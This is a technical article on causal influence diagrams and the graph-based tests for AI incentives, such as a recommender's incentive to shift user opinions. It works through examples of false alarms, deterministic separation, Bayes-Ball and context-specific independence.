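# When graph-based tests of AI incentives give the wrong answer

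## What a graph-based incentive test claims

A causal influence diagram is a picture of a decision problem. Its nodes are variables, its arrows run from causes to effects, and special node shapes mark what an agent decides and what it tries to maximise. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices. AI safety researchers use them to predict how a machine-learning system will behave if training makes it good at its objective. For example, they might ask whether a recommender would get more clicks by changing its users' opinions, or whether a model that predicts students' grades would do better by treating applicants of different races differently.

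Before a system exists, hardly anyone can answer questions like these with numbers. The arrows in a diagram are easier to determine, because many of them follow from design choices, such as which data the system receives and what its reward measures. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives tests for four kinds of incentive that use only the arrows. Each test, called a graphical criterion, has an exact guarantee that people who read incentives off a diagram can easily mistake for a stronger one.

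### Diagrams, models and policies

A causal influence diagram has decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and structure nodes for everything else. A variable with an arrow into a decision node is called an observation, because the agent sees it before choosing. The arrows may not form a loop, and none may leave a utility node. All four tests cover only diagrams with a single decision, but choosing a complete strategy for a long task can count as one decision.

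Suppose a recommender picks posts for a user to maximise clicks. D is its decision, 0 for apolitical posts and 1 for political ones. O is the user's opinion after reading them, and U is the number of clicks. The posts affect the opinion, and both affect clicks, so the arrows are D → O, O → U and D → U. Everitt and colleagues illustrate their framework with this same diagram. Using invented numbers, let O = D and U = 0.5D + O.

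The arrows and these two functions form a specified model, which the technical literature calls a structural causal influence model. In any specified model, every variable except the decision has a function that depends on its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and its own noise term. The model also gives probabilities for the noise terms, which are independent of one another. The recommender above has no noise. Many other specified models fit the same three arrows. For example, opinions might follow the posts only half of the time, or political posts might make people less likely to click. A function may also ignore a parent, so an arrow means that a direct dependence is possible, and a missing arrow rules one out.

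A policy is a rule that turns the agent's observations into a decision, possibly with some randomness. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected utility possible in the specified model. This recommender observes nothing, so its policy is just the probability that it picks D = 1. Apolitical posts get 0 clicks and political posts get 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the only optimal policy is to show political posts every time.

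### When one variable carries news about another

Some of the tests depend on whether a variable would add any information to what the agent already sees. The standard graph test for this is d-separation. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains it with a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot measure. The system sees a step count from a fitness tracker and a rough walking distance that another program estimates from the step count alone.

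Physical activity → step count → walking distance is a chain. Information passes along a chain until someone observes the middle variable. Once the system has the step count, the walking distance adds no information about physical activity, because the distance is derived only from the step count.

The path step count ← physical activity → fitness is a fork because physical activity causes both step count and fitness. The step count therefore carries information about fitness. If the system could observe physical activity itself, the step count would provide no further information about fitness through this path.

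A collider works the opposite way. Suppose a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm (burglar → alarm ← earthquake). The two causes are independent, and the path between them is closed while nobody observes the alarm. The path opens when someone observes the alarm or one of its consequences, such as a call from the security company. Learning of an earthquake then makes a burglar less likely.

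A path is closed if any junction on it is closed. A set of observed variables d-separates two others if it closes every path between them; otherwise the two are d-connected. Given the observed variables, X and Y are independent in every specified model on the graph if they are d-separated, and dependent in at least one if they are d-connected. Carey (2024) adds, in the doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all models. This "almost all" result does not carry over to incentives.

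### Knowing and responding

Value of information goes back to the decision analyst Ronald Howard in 1966. It is the amount by which the best attainable expected utility rises if the agent can observe a variable X before deciding. Write V* for the best attainable expected utility, and compare the model with an arrow from X to the decision against the same model without that arrow. X has positive value of information if

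$$V^*(\text{with } X \to D) > V^*(\text{without } X \to D).$$

In one of Carey's examples, a player earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin landed and 0 for a wrong guess. Seeing the coin before guessing raises the player's expected earnings from 0.5 to 1, so the value of information is 0.5. The definition applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, because an agent cannot observe the effects of a decision before making it.

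The graphical criterion applies to the diagram with an arrow from X to the decision D, added if it is missing. The diagram admits positive value of information for X exactly when D and the agent's other observations fail to d-separate X from the utility nodes downstream of D. An observation that meets this condition is called requisite, meaning that d-separation cannot show it to be useless. For the calorie recommender, the step count is requisite and the walking distance is not. The diagram also admits positive value of information for physical activity, which the system never observes.

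A response incentive concerns what moves the decision. A policy responds to X if setting X to some value by outside intervention would change the decision in at least one circumstance. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it:

$$\text{for every optimal } \pi^* \text{ there are } x, \varepsilon \text{ such that } D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

Here ε is one setting of all the noise terms, and D with the subscript x is the decision that the same policy would produce if someone set X to x. The agent does not choose a new policy in response to the intervention. To apply the criterion, we delete every arrow into the decision that comes from a nonrequisite observation. The diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if a directed path from X to the decision remains.

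Everitt and colleagues apply this test to a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their hypothetical cohort, race influences which high school a student attended, the high school influences the quality of education, and education determines the grade. The predictor sees the high school and the student's gender, which has no effect on grades. Gender is nonrequisite, so the test removes its arrow to the prediction and rules out a response incentive on gender. The path race → high school → prediction remains, so a response incentive on race is possible. If a specified model has that incentive, every optimal predictor violates counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a person's sensitive attribute not change the decision. Hiding the high school from the predictor removes the path.

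The same example shows how value of information differs from a response incentive. While the predictor sees the high school, race has no value of information, because it would add nothing about the grade that the high school doesn't already provide. The diagram still admits a response incentive on race. After the redesign, race could improve the prediction if the predictor had access to it, but there is no response incentive on race because nothing the predictor sees depends on it.

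### Controlling

Value of control is the amount by which the best attainable expected utility rises if the agent may also set the variable X. Formally, the agent may replace the function that determines X with a function g of its own choosing, which can use only the inputs that X already has. X has positive value of control if

$$\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_g].$$

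In the coin game the value of control is again 0.5, since a player who cannot see the coin but can fix it at heads will always guess right. A diagram admits positive value of control for X if and only if a directed path runs from X to a utility node after arrows from nonrequisite observations are deleted. The step count qualifies, because a more accurate count would lead to better calorie advice. The walking distance does not qualify, because its only path to fitness runs through a decision that can be made equally well without it.

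This definition does not require that the agent be able to influence the variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always value control over its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no way to bring it about. Predicting behaviour requires a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive, which includes only influence that the decision actually has.

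Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, give an informal way to think about it. Imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy alone would change the agent's utility, X has an instrumental control incentive. In symbols, the condition is that for every optimal policy

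$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa].$$

Here, pa is what the agent observes, and X_d is the value X would have taken under the alternative decision d. The utility on the left is what the agent gets when X takes that value but its actual decision still affects utility through every other path. The 2021 paper does not specify how to choose d. Carey and colleagues state that one alternative decision is enough, in one situation that has a positive probability.

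For the recommender, the two copies of the decision give four combinations.

| Posts acting directly on clicks | Posts acting through opinion | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| political (1) | political (1) | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| political (1) | apolitical (0) | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| apolitical (0) | political (1) | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| apolitical (0) | apolitical (0) | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The optimal policy earns 1.5. If user opinion instead takes the value it would have under D = 0, while the political posts keep their direct effect, the policy earns 0.5. Because these values differ and there is only one optimal policy, user opinion has an instrumental control incentive in this model.

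No user reads political posts and comes away with the opinion that apolitical posts would have produced. The calculation works because the functions are known. Carey explains that, for a real system, experiments can determine a quantity that combines the outcomes of incompatible interventions only with added assumptions that experiments cannot check. This limit applies to any claim to have measured such an incentive.

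The ≠ sign in the formula means that the effect on opinion only has to change the number of clicks, even though the word "incentive" suggests a gain. Suppose that clicks were U = 2D − O, so that the change in opinion reduced them. Political posts would still be the best choice, with 2 − 1 = 1 click against 0. If the posts stayed political but opinion took the value it would have under D = 0, there would be 2 clicks. This differs from 1, so opinion has an instrumental control incentive here too, although the recommender would do better without affecting it.

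Under the graphical criterion, a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. A variable that the decision changes as a side effect, with no directed path to a utility node, does not meet this criterion, however large the change.

Everitt and colleagues use the criterion to redesign a fuller version of the recommender, in which the system also has a model of the user's original opinions. Every node other than the decision admits value of control, even the original opinions, which the posts come too late to affect. Only the clicks and the influenced opinions lie on a path from posts to clicks, so only they admit an instrumental control incentive. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. In the new diagram,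 no path leads from the influenced opinions to the reward, so the diagram no longer admits an instrumental control incentive on them.

### Sound and complete

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four criteria are sound and complete, in the exact sense of both terms.

- **Soundness:** if the criterion rules an incentive out, no specified model on that diagram has it.
- **Completeness:** if the criterion flags an incentive, at least one specified model on that diagram has it.

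The graphical criterion for an instrumental control incentive is sound because effects travel only along directed paths. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision does not change X. If no directed path leads from X to a utility node, changing X does not change utility. In either case, the two sides of the formula are equal. The argument does not assume that the agent is optimal, so even a badly trained agent cannot affect its utility through a variable that the criterion rules out. It also does not depend on the functions or probabilities, so a designer can rely on the result before knowing them.

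Completeness is a much weaker guarantee. A diagram admits an incentive if some model on its graph has that incentive, so the proofs only need to construct one such model for each flagged diagram. The system under study may be a different model on the same graph and may not have the incentive.

Adding one variable to the recommender shows how different two models with the same arrows can be. Let X be 1 at weekends and 0 on weekdays, with equal probability. The recommender sees X before it chooses, and people click more at weekends whatever they are shown: U = 0.5D + O + X. Because X has its own arrow to clicks, the criteria flag it for both value of information and a response incentive. However, political posts get 1.5 more clicks than apolitical ones on weekdays and weekends alike, so knowing the day does not raise expected clicks, and the optimal policy does not depend on it. If the arrows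 stay the same but the recommender instead gets 1 click when D equals X and none otherwise, knowing the day raises expected clicks by 0.5, and every optimal policy responds to it. A test that uses only the arrows must give the same answer for both models.

The phrase "almost all" also misleads people here. X and clicks are dependent in both weekend models, as they are in almost every model on this graph. But Everitt and colleagues warn that dependence does not imply any change in the utility that an optimal policy can attain. In the first weekend model, political posts remain the best choice on both sorts of day even if any of the coefficients changes slightly, so there is a whole region of models around that one in which the criterion flags an incentive that does not exist.

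The criteria are not badly designed. They are complete, which means that no test using only the arrows could clear more variables without also clearing some that have an incentive in some model. To flag fewer variables, a test also needs information about the functions or the probabilities. The paper concedes that its results do not help compare the strength of incentives, and that the causal relationships must already be known.

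### How a prediction can go wrong

A false alarm is an incentive that the graph admits but the specified model lacks. The weekend variable gives two false alarms, and the original recommender has one. User opinion lies on a path to clicks, so the graph admits positive value of control for it. But in the model with U = 0.5D + O, the optimal policy already brings opinion to 1. Letting the recommender set opinion directly would still yield 1.5 clicks, so control adds nothing. Opinion therefore has an instrumental control incentive but zero value of control in this model. False alarms are compatible with completeness.

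Unflagged influence occurs when an agent's behaviour affects or depends on a variable for which the criterion finds no incentive. In the grade predictor example, the criterion finds no incentive to respond to gender. Soundness then guarantees that at least one optimal policy does not respond to gender, but others may. If two predictions are equally good for some applicants, a predictor can choose between them by gender without losing accuracy. Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that unfairness towards a gender remains possible in this diagram, though it is not incentivised.

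The criterion is sound, which means that if it rules out an incentive for a variable, no model with that graph has that incentive, whatever its numerical values. If the criterion appears to miss an incentive, either the graph is wrong or the definition was not applied as written.

The diagram may lack an arrow that the real system has. This could happen with the redesigned recommender, whose click predictor must estimate what the original user would click on. If the predictor also absorbs the opinion changes that earlier posts caused, the diagram omits a path from posts through opinion to reward, which the test would have flagged on a correct diagram. Even when the arrows are right, the behaviour may fall outside the definition of an incentive, as side effects do. The choice of what to draw as the agent can also matter, since a system of several interacting learners may behave as though it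 had an incentive that the single-agent test does not find in any one of them.

The remaining way to go wrong can occur even when the graph is correct: the trained policy may not follow an incentive that the specified model has. All four definitions refer to optimal policies or to the best attainable utility. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis assumes an agent "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals, but training need not produce one. Suppose a recommender shows political posts with probability p and gets 1.5p clicks. Its regret, the gap between the best attainable expected utility and what its policy achieves, is 1.5(1 − p). If training leaves it at p = 0, its regret is 1.5 and it never changes anyone's opinion. Opinion still has an instrumental control incentive in the model, because that incentive is defined in terms of optimal policies. Everitt and colleagues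 list computational constraints and the choice of learning algorithm among the other factors that shape behaviour.

An incentive that a policy fails to follow can look like a false alarm to an outside observer. Suppose a diagram flags user opinion, but the recommender does not change opinions. Opinions may not react to posts, so that O = 0 whatever the system shows and U = 0.5D. Then there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion, and a recommender that always shows political posts has zero regret. Or opinions may react, but the recommender has not learned that showing political posts increases utility. Observing users' opinions is not enough to tell these cases apart. Doing so requires the specified model, or at least a good estimate of the highest utility any policy could achieve in it.

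## Variables fixed by other variables: the work of 1988 to 1998

Even when people don't fully know the functions behind a diagram, they often know that some variable has no randomness of its own, because a program computes it or a rule defines it. Between 1988 and 1998, researchers worked out how to add this fact to the arrows, which removes some false alarms. *Exploiting Functional Dependencies in Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (Wellman, 1990) credits the idea of marking such variables in numerical influence diagrams to *Probabilistic Inference and Influence Diagrams* (Shachter, 1988).

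### A sensor that adds nothing

Two fair coins, A and B, land 0 or 1, and the agent sees both. A third variable, W = A XOR B, is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. The agent cannot see W, but it sees a sensor X that reports W correctly 90% of the time. It then picks D, and its utility U is 1 if D = W and 0 otherwise. The arrows are A → W, B → W, W → X, W → U, D → U, A → D, B → D and X → D.

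The path X ← W → U is a fork, and W is unobserved, so the path is open under d-separation. X is therefore requisite, and the diagram admits both positive value of information and a response incentive for X, but this model has neither. An agent that sees both coins can work out W and earn 1 every time, with or without the sensor, so the value of information is 1 − 1 = 0. If the agent could see the first coin but not B, the sensor would raise its expected earnings from 0.5, which it would get by guessing, to 0.9.

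Geiger, Verma and Pearl (1989) explain in *d-Separation* that d-separation finds every independence that the arrows alone guarantee. But the sensor's graph also fits distributions in which W only usually equals A XOR B, and in those the sensor carries information about W that the coins do not. Once we know that A and B fully determine W, we can rule out those distributions, and the remaining ones have more independences in common.

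### Deterministic separation

Verma and Pearl (1988), in *Causal Networks*, pointed out that graphs with deterministic nodes contain more information than d-separation can extract. They added one rule, which also closes a path if the observed variables determine a node on it, and called the new test ID-separation. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, called it D-separation, with a capital D. The name "deterministic separation" is harder to confuse with d-separation.

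To use the test, we need to know which nodes the observations determine. Shachter (1998), in *Bayes-Ball*, gives a recursive rule. Let K be the set of observed nodes, F the set of deterministic nodes, and Pa(i) the parents of node i. The functionally determined set is

$$F_K \leftarrow K \cup \{i \in F : \mathrm{Pa}(i) \subseteq F_K\}.$$

F_K starts as the set of observed nodes, K, and grows by adding every deterministic node whose parents are all in it, until there are none left to add. A path is open if every collider on it is in K or has a descendant in K, and no other node on it is in F_K. Pearl and colleagues word the condition slightly differently, requiring that no node on the path be determined. If an observed node counts as determining itself, their wording would wrongly close paths at observed colliders. Shachter's version avoids this by exempting colliders.

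The test for the sensor X starts with K = {A, B, D}. The first pass adds W because both of its parents are in the set. The reward U is a function of D and W, so the second pass adds U. The third pass adds nothing. X makes random errors, so it stays out of the set even though its only parent, W, is in it. Since W is in the set, the path X ← W → U is closed. No other path is open, so X is nonrequisite.

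The result also changes the test for response incentives. After we delete the arrow from X to the decision, no directed path from W to the decision remains, so the test rules out a response incentive on both W and X. This is correct, although the reward depends on W. If someone changed W from outside and left the coins alone, the agent would still choose A XOR B and lose.

None of these steps depends on the function being XOR, so they would work equally well if W were 1 only when both coins land 1. The mark on W means only that some function of the two coins determines W's value, so a designer can apply the test without knowing that function or any probabilities. Pearl and colleagues state that the test is sound and complete for graphs with such marks, meaning that it finds exactly the independences that hold in every distribution that fits both the arrows and the marks. *Identifying Causal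 Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) relies on this completeness in a proof about eliminating deterministic variables from a graph.

Another version of the test shows why it works. Shachter (1991), in *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence*, redraws the diagram so that the arrows out of each unobserved deterministic node start from its parents instead. In the sensor example, A → X and B → X replace W → X, while A → U and B → U replace W → U. The two coins are now the only common causes of X and U, and the agent sees both, so ordinary d-separation closes the paths between X and U. The new diagram works only for questions about information. It has no arrow from W to the sensor, so it would give the wrong answer about how setting W affects the sensor.

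### Deterministic means without noise

In a specified model, every variable except the decision is a function of its parents and its own noise term, so calling a variable deterministic means only that it has no noise.

Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, treat the noise as a variable that selects which function computes the child's value from its parents' values. W and its two parents each have two values, so there are four combinations of inputs and 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. In the sensor example, the noise selects XOR with certainty.

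Now suppose that W flips to its opposite value with probability q = 0.2. The noise selects XOR with probability 0.8 and the opposite function with probability 0.2. W is no longer deterministic, so we must remove the mark, and the test flags X again. This time it is right to do so. Without the sensor, the agent's best guess is A XOR B, which is correct 80% of the time. With the sensor, the agent has to choose when the sensor and the coins disagree, and there are two ways this can happen:

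- W did not flip and the sensor is wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.
- W flipped and the sensor is right, with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The agent should trust the sensor. It then earns 0.9 on average, so the value of information is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. The coins are now useless, because an agent that sees only the sensor also earns 0.9. However, if flips in W are rare enough, the sensor X stays worthless.

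Some authors draw the noise terms as separate nodes, as *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) does when it restates deterministic separation. Every ordinary variable is then a deterministic function of its parents, because the noise is one of them. But this alone does not rule out an incentive involving the sensor. The recursive rule cannot add W to the set because nobody observes the noise node. The designer must also know that the noise node can be deleted.

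A method can also lose information by making a deterministic node look uncertain. Shachter traces an error in an earlier algorithm by Geiger to a step that could do this.

### Bayes-Ball

Bayes-Ball, Shachter's 1998 algorithm, finds the requisite observations without first computing the functionally determined set or listing every path. It follows an imaginary ball through the diagram. For a single decision, the ball starts at the utility nodes downstream of it, as if it had arrived there from a child. The algorithm ignores the arrows into the decision and treats the decision as observed. At each node, the next move depends on the kind of node and the direction the ball came from.

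| Node | Ball arrives from a child | Ball arrives from a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved, with noise | goes to all parents and all children | goes to all children |
| Unobserved, deterministic | goes to all parents | goes to all children |
| Observed | stops | goes to all parents |

The requisite observations are the ones that the ball reaches. The algorithm ends when the ball has no new moves to make.

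The two kinds of unobserved node differ only when the ball arrives from a child, because only a node with noise then sends it back down to its children. A deterministic node can still get the ball back from an unobserved parent with noise, and it then passes the ball on to its children. But if the observations determine all the parents, the ball never returns to the node. The rules therefore give the same result as checking the functionally determined set.

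In the sensor example, the ball starts at U and goes to D, where it stops, and to W. If W has noise, the ball goes from W up to A and B and down to X, so all three observations are requisite. If W is deterministic, the ball goes up to A and B, stops there, and never reaches X. If the agent could not see B, the ball would bounce back from B to W and continue to X, which fits the sensor's value of 0.4 in that case.

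Shachter also applies the algorithm to a problem with two decisions, in which someone designs an experiment and later acts on the result. The unobserved state of the world affects a history that the person already knows, the result of the experiment, and the benefit of the action. The design affects the result and has a cost. Before acting, the person knows the history, the design and the result.

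The algorithm begins with the later decision, the action. The ball starts at the benefit and goes to the action, where it stops, and to the state of the world, from which it goes down to the history and the result. Because the result is observed and the ball reached it from a parent, the ball then goes up to the result's other parent, the design. All three observations are requisite for the action. The design is included because the same result can mean different things in different experiments. Shachter then replaces the action with its optimal policy, a deterministic function of these observations, and continues backwards to the choice of design, for which the history is requisite.

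Suppose instead that the person will see the state of the world before acting. The ball from the benefit now stops at the state, so the person needs neither the history nor the result to choose an action. The algorithm still lists the history as requisite for the design, because the history helps to predict the state and therefore the value of the whole problem. But Shachter notes that if the total value is the sum of the cost and benefit terms, the best design does not depend on the history. Nobody will need the experiment's result, so the person should choose the cheapest design whatever the history was. Information can therefore be necessary for calculating the value of a decision problem without affecting the best choice.

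The algorithm is fast enough for large diagrams. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and arrows, even when there are many decisions. The fastest earlier method took time proportional to the size of the graph multiplied by the number of decisions.

### Two copies of one coin

Some useless observations remain flagged even when we mark every deterministic node. Let S be a hidden fair coin, and let the agent see two exact copies of it, X₁ and X₂. The agent earns 1 if D = S. The arrows are S → X₁, S → X₂, X₁ → D, X₂ → D, S → U and D → U. The table compares the agent's best expected reward here with that in the earlier coin problem, without the sensor or any flips.

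| The agent sees | Copies X₁ and X₂, reward for D = S | Coins A and B, reward for D = A XOR B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| only the first | 1 | 0.5 |
| only the second | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

An agent with one copy gains nothing from the other, so each has a value of information of 0, although the two together have a value of 0.5. In the coin problem, one coin has no value alone, but adding the second raises the reward by 0.5. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* uses a similar pair of coins, with a prize that depends on whether they match, to show that two variables can be informative together when neither is informative alone.

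Deterministic separation does not rule out an incentive for either copy. To test X₁, we take K = {X₂, D}. S is random, so the recursive rule cannot add it, and without S it cannot add X₁ or U. The path X₁ ← S → U therefore stays open. The rule works from parents to children, but here the agent learns the value of the parent S from its child X₂. The same happens when we test X₂, with the two copies swapped.

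The value of a deterministic child does not always determine the values of its parents. Shachter's tutorial describes a security system in which several detectors share a power supply. If a detector stops working, the fault may be in its own sensor or in the power supply. A mark on X₂ means only that X₂ is some function of S, and that function could be constant. If it were, an agent that saw X₂ would gain 0.5 from seeing X₁. A sound test that uses only the arrows and the marks therefore has to flag X₁. Clearing X₁ would require the further information that the function is invertible, so that X₂ determines S. Shachter suggested recording this kind of information as an extension of Bayes-Ball.

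Neither copy has a response incentive, because the optimal policy D = X₂ ignores X₁ and the optimal policy D = X₁ ignores X₂. Everitt and colleagues use a general form of this in their completeness proof, where they rely on the fact that if every optimal policy depends on an observation, removing that observation must lower the best attainable utility. Removing one copy here does not lower it. S does have a response incentive, because every optimal policy chooses 1 when both copies show 1 and 0 when both show 0. Turning over the hidden coin therefore changes both copies and the decision.

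The copies never disagree in the model, so a policy can do anything when they disagree and still be optimal. If someone changes only one copy, the effect on the decision therefore depends on which optimal policy the agent has learned. An experimenter who changed X₁ and saw the decision change would learn something about this agent's policy, but would not have found a response incentive on X₁.

Redrawing the diagram corrects the test's answer about X₂ but makes its answer about S wrong. If we replace S → X₁ with X₁ → S and mark S as deterministic, the joint probabilities of the coin and its copies stay the same. Seeing X₁ now determines S, so the test clears X₂. But the new arrow means that the copy causes the coin. After we delete the arrow from X₂ to the decision, no directed path from S to the decision remains, and the test would rule out a response incentive that S really has, even though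 the diagram represents the probabilities correctly.

Copies also make it risky to delete several observations at once, as the response incentive criterion does. If we deleted the arrows from both X₁ and X₂ because each has zero value, the agent's expected reward would fall from 1 to 0.5. This cannot happen with ordinary d-separation, because it satisfies a rule called intersection. If X₁ is irrelevant given X₂ by d-separation, and X₂ is irrelevant given X₁, then the pair is also irrelevant. Pearl and colleagues note that probabilities always satisfy this rule when every combination of values has a positive probability. Exact copies break that condition because any combination in which their values differ has zero probability.

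Deterministic separation does not always obey the intersection rule. Suppose the agent observes a fair coin C and a relay R that copies it exactly, and earns utility U = 1 if its decision D equals R. Given C, the recursive rule treats R as fixed too, so the test marks R as nonrequisite. Given R, the chain C → R → U is blocked, so the test marks C as nonrequisite. Deleting both arrows into the decision would leave the agent guessing and hide the response incentive on C, since every optimal policy changes its decision when someone sets C to the other value. An analyst who uses deterministic separation should therefore delete one arrow and repeat the test before deleting another. Bayes-Ball avoids this mistake because its ball goes from U to R and stops there, so R stays requisite and only C drops out.

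## Dependencies that hold only in some circumstances: work since 1996

The parents of a variable marked as deterministic fix its value, but some of them may matter only some of the time. *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* (Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen, 2020) gives the example of an antibiotic. The dose normally affects the number of bacteria, but it has no effect if a mutation has made the bacteria resistant. An ordinary diagram has the same arrow from dose to bacteria in both cases.

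In *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996) define independence that holds only in some circumstances and build a separation test on it. They remark that this independence is usually common in influence diagrams, because an action often has an effect only under certain conditions. A graphical criterion that ignores those conditions can flag a path whose arrows are never all active at the same time.

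### Independence in one context

A context c is an assignment of values to a set of variables C. X and Y are contextually independent given Z and the context c if

$$P(X \mid Z, c, Y) = P(X \mid Z, c) \quad \text{whenever } P(Y, Z, c) > 0.$$

Ordinary conditional independence requires this equation to hold for every value of C, while context-specific independence requires it to hold for only one. If X is the number of bacteria and Y is the dose, the equation holds when the mutation is present and fails when it is absent.

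Independences of this kind appear as repeated rows in a probability table, which gives a variable's distribution for each combination of its parents' values. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a variable has three two-valued parents, so its table has eight rows, but two of the parents make no difference when the third is true. A tree can store the same table with less repetition. It branches on the third parent first and ends in a single distribution if that parent is true. If that parent is false, the tree branches on the other two, which adds four distributions, so it needs five in total instead of eight.

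An arrow from Y to X is vacuous in a context if X does not depend on Y there. The tree for X makes this easy to check: the arrow is vacuous if Y appears on none of the branches that fit the context. The separation test then has three steps:

1. Choose a context.
2. Delete every arrow that is vacuous in that context.
3. Apply d-separation to the remaining graph, treating the context variables as observed.

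Boutilier and colleagues prove that this test is sound, so any independence it finds holds in every distribution that fits the arrows and the recorded local independences.

### The gated recommender

Suppose the recommender from the first section now works under a switch G, which it can neither see nor affect. G is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Posts influence opinion only when G = 0, so O = D in that case and O = 0 otherwise. Opinion influences clicks only when G = 1, so U = 0.5D + G × O.

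| G | Posts D | Opinion O | Clicks U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | apolitical (0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | political (1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | apolitical (0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | political (1) | 0 | 0.5 |

The arrows are D → O, G → O, O → U, G → U and D → U. Both arrows on the path D → O → U represent real dependencies. When G = 0, different posts produce different opinions, and when G = 1, a different opinion would produce a different number of clicks. The graphical criterion therefore indicates an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

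The only optimal policy is to show political posts, which earn 0.5 clicks whatever the value of the switch, G. To check for the incentive, we keep the political posts but give opinion the value it would have under apolitical posts, which is 0. When G = 0, this changes opinion from 1 to 0, but clicks stay at 0.5 because opinion has no effect on them. When G = 1, opinion is already 0. Expected clicks are therefore 0.5 in both cases, so opinion has no instrumental control incentive and the flag is a false alarm.

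Deleting vacuous arrows gives the same answer without the arithmetic. The switch G has only two values. O → U disappears when G = 0, and D → O disappears when G = 1, so neither remaining graph has a directed path from the decision through opinion to clicks. The result would be the same if the coefficient on D were 5 instead of 0.5, or if G were 1 on only one day in a hundred.

Opinion still has positive value of control. A recommender that could set opinion directly would set it to 1 and earn 0.5 when G = 0 and 1.5 when G = 1, for an average of 1. The value of control is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which equals P(G = 1). The reverse was true of the original recommender, where opinion had an instrumental control incentive but zero value of control.

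This way of ruling out an incentive works only if the decision cannot affect the switch. Suppose political posts turn it off, so that G = 1 − D, and the direct reward is now for apolitical posts: U = 0.5(1 − D) + G × O. Apolitical posts give G = 1, O = 0 and 0.5 clicks. Political posts give G = 0, O = 1 and no clicks, so the recommender should show apolitical ones. The two arrows are still never active together. But if O were 1, as it would be under political posts, while D and G kept their values under apolitical posts, there would be 1.5 clicks. Opinion now has an instrumental control incentive, because the formula combines an opinion from one setting of the switch with clicks from the other.

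Before deleting an arrow, an analyst must also check that the function ignores the parent, not just that the probabilities are unchanged. Suppose a decision D either leaves a hidden fair coin alone or turns it over. M is the side that then shows, O is a copy of M, and the agent earns 1 if O and M differ and 0 otherwise. M is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under either decision, so D → M counts as vacuous under the 1996 definition, and deleting it would leave no path from D to O. Yet O has an instrumental control incentive, because the agent always earns 0 but would earn 1 if O took the value it would have had under the other decision while M stayed the same. In the gated recommender, the functions do ignore the inputs whose arrows we delete.

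### A small leak in the gate

Suppose that the gate is imperfect. When G = 1, political posts still change opinion with probability e, so O = D with that probability and O = 0 otherwise. Political posts now earn an average of 0.5 + e when G = 1, and 0.5 when G = 0 as before. If opinion instead takes the value it would have under apolitical posts, they earn 0.5 in both cases. The difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \mathbb{E}[U_{O_0}] = \bigl(0.5 + e\,P(G=1)\bigr) - 0.5 = e\,P(G=1).$$

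An instrumental control incentive therefore exists whenever e is above zero. The value of control is (1 − e) × P(G = 1), which falls as e rises because the posts do more of what direct control would do.

| Leak e | Size of the instrumental control incentive | Value of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Showing political posts is optimal for every value of e, so nobody could detect the leak from the recommender's choices. Experiments on users might also miss it. If e = 0.001 and users respond independently, an experimenter who showed political posts to 1,000 users while G = 1 would have about a 37% chance of seeing no opinion change. The separation test depends on the posts never influencing opinion in that context, but such data can show only that they rarely do.

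Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating nearly equal entries in a probability table as equal, which makes the tree smaller and calculations faster but less accurate. Ignoring a leak of 0.001 is probably harmless when predicting clicks, but when the aim is to rule out an incentive, the same approximation would make a small incentive look like none.

### Decisions that seem to depend on each other

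The same problem arises in games. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001; journal version 2003), Koller and Milch extend influence diagrams to several agents, each with its own decision and utility nodes. They ask when someone choosing a rule for one decision needs to know the rule used for another.

"Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games" defines a decision D as strategically relying on another decision D′ if some rule for D is optimal under one set of strategies but stops being optimal when only the rule at D′ changes. In its main example, a tree in Bob's garden blocks Alice's view of the ocean, and she is thinking of poisoning it. Bob cannot see whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick and can call a tree doctor. Alice's choice relies on Bob's, since poison is less useful if he calls a doctor whenever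 the tree looks sick. Bob's choice does not rely on Alice's, because once he knows the tree's condition, knowing whether she poisoned it would not help him predict whether it will die.

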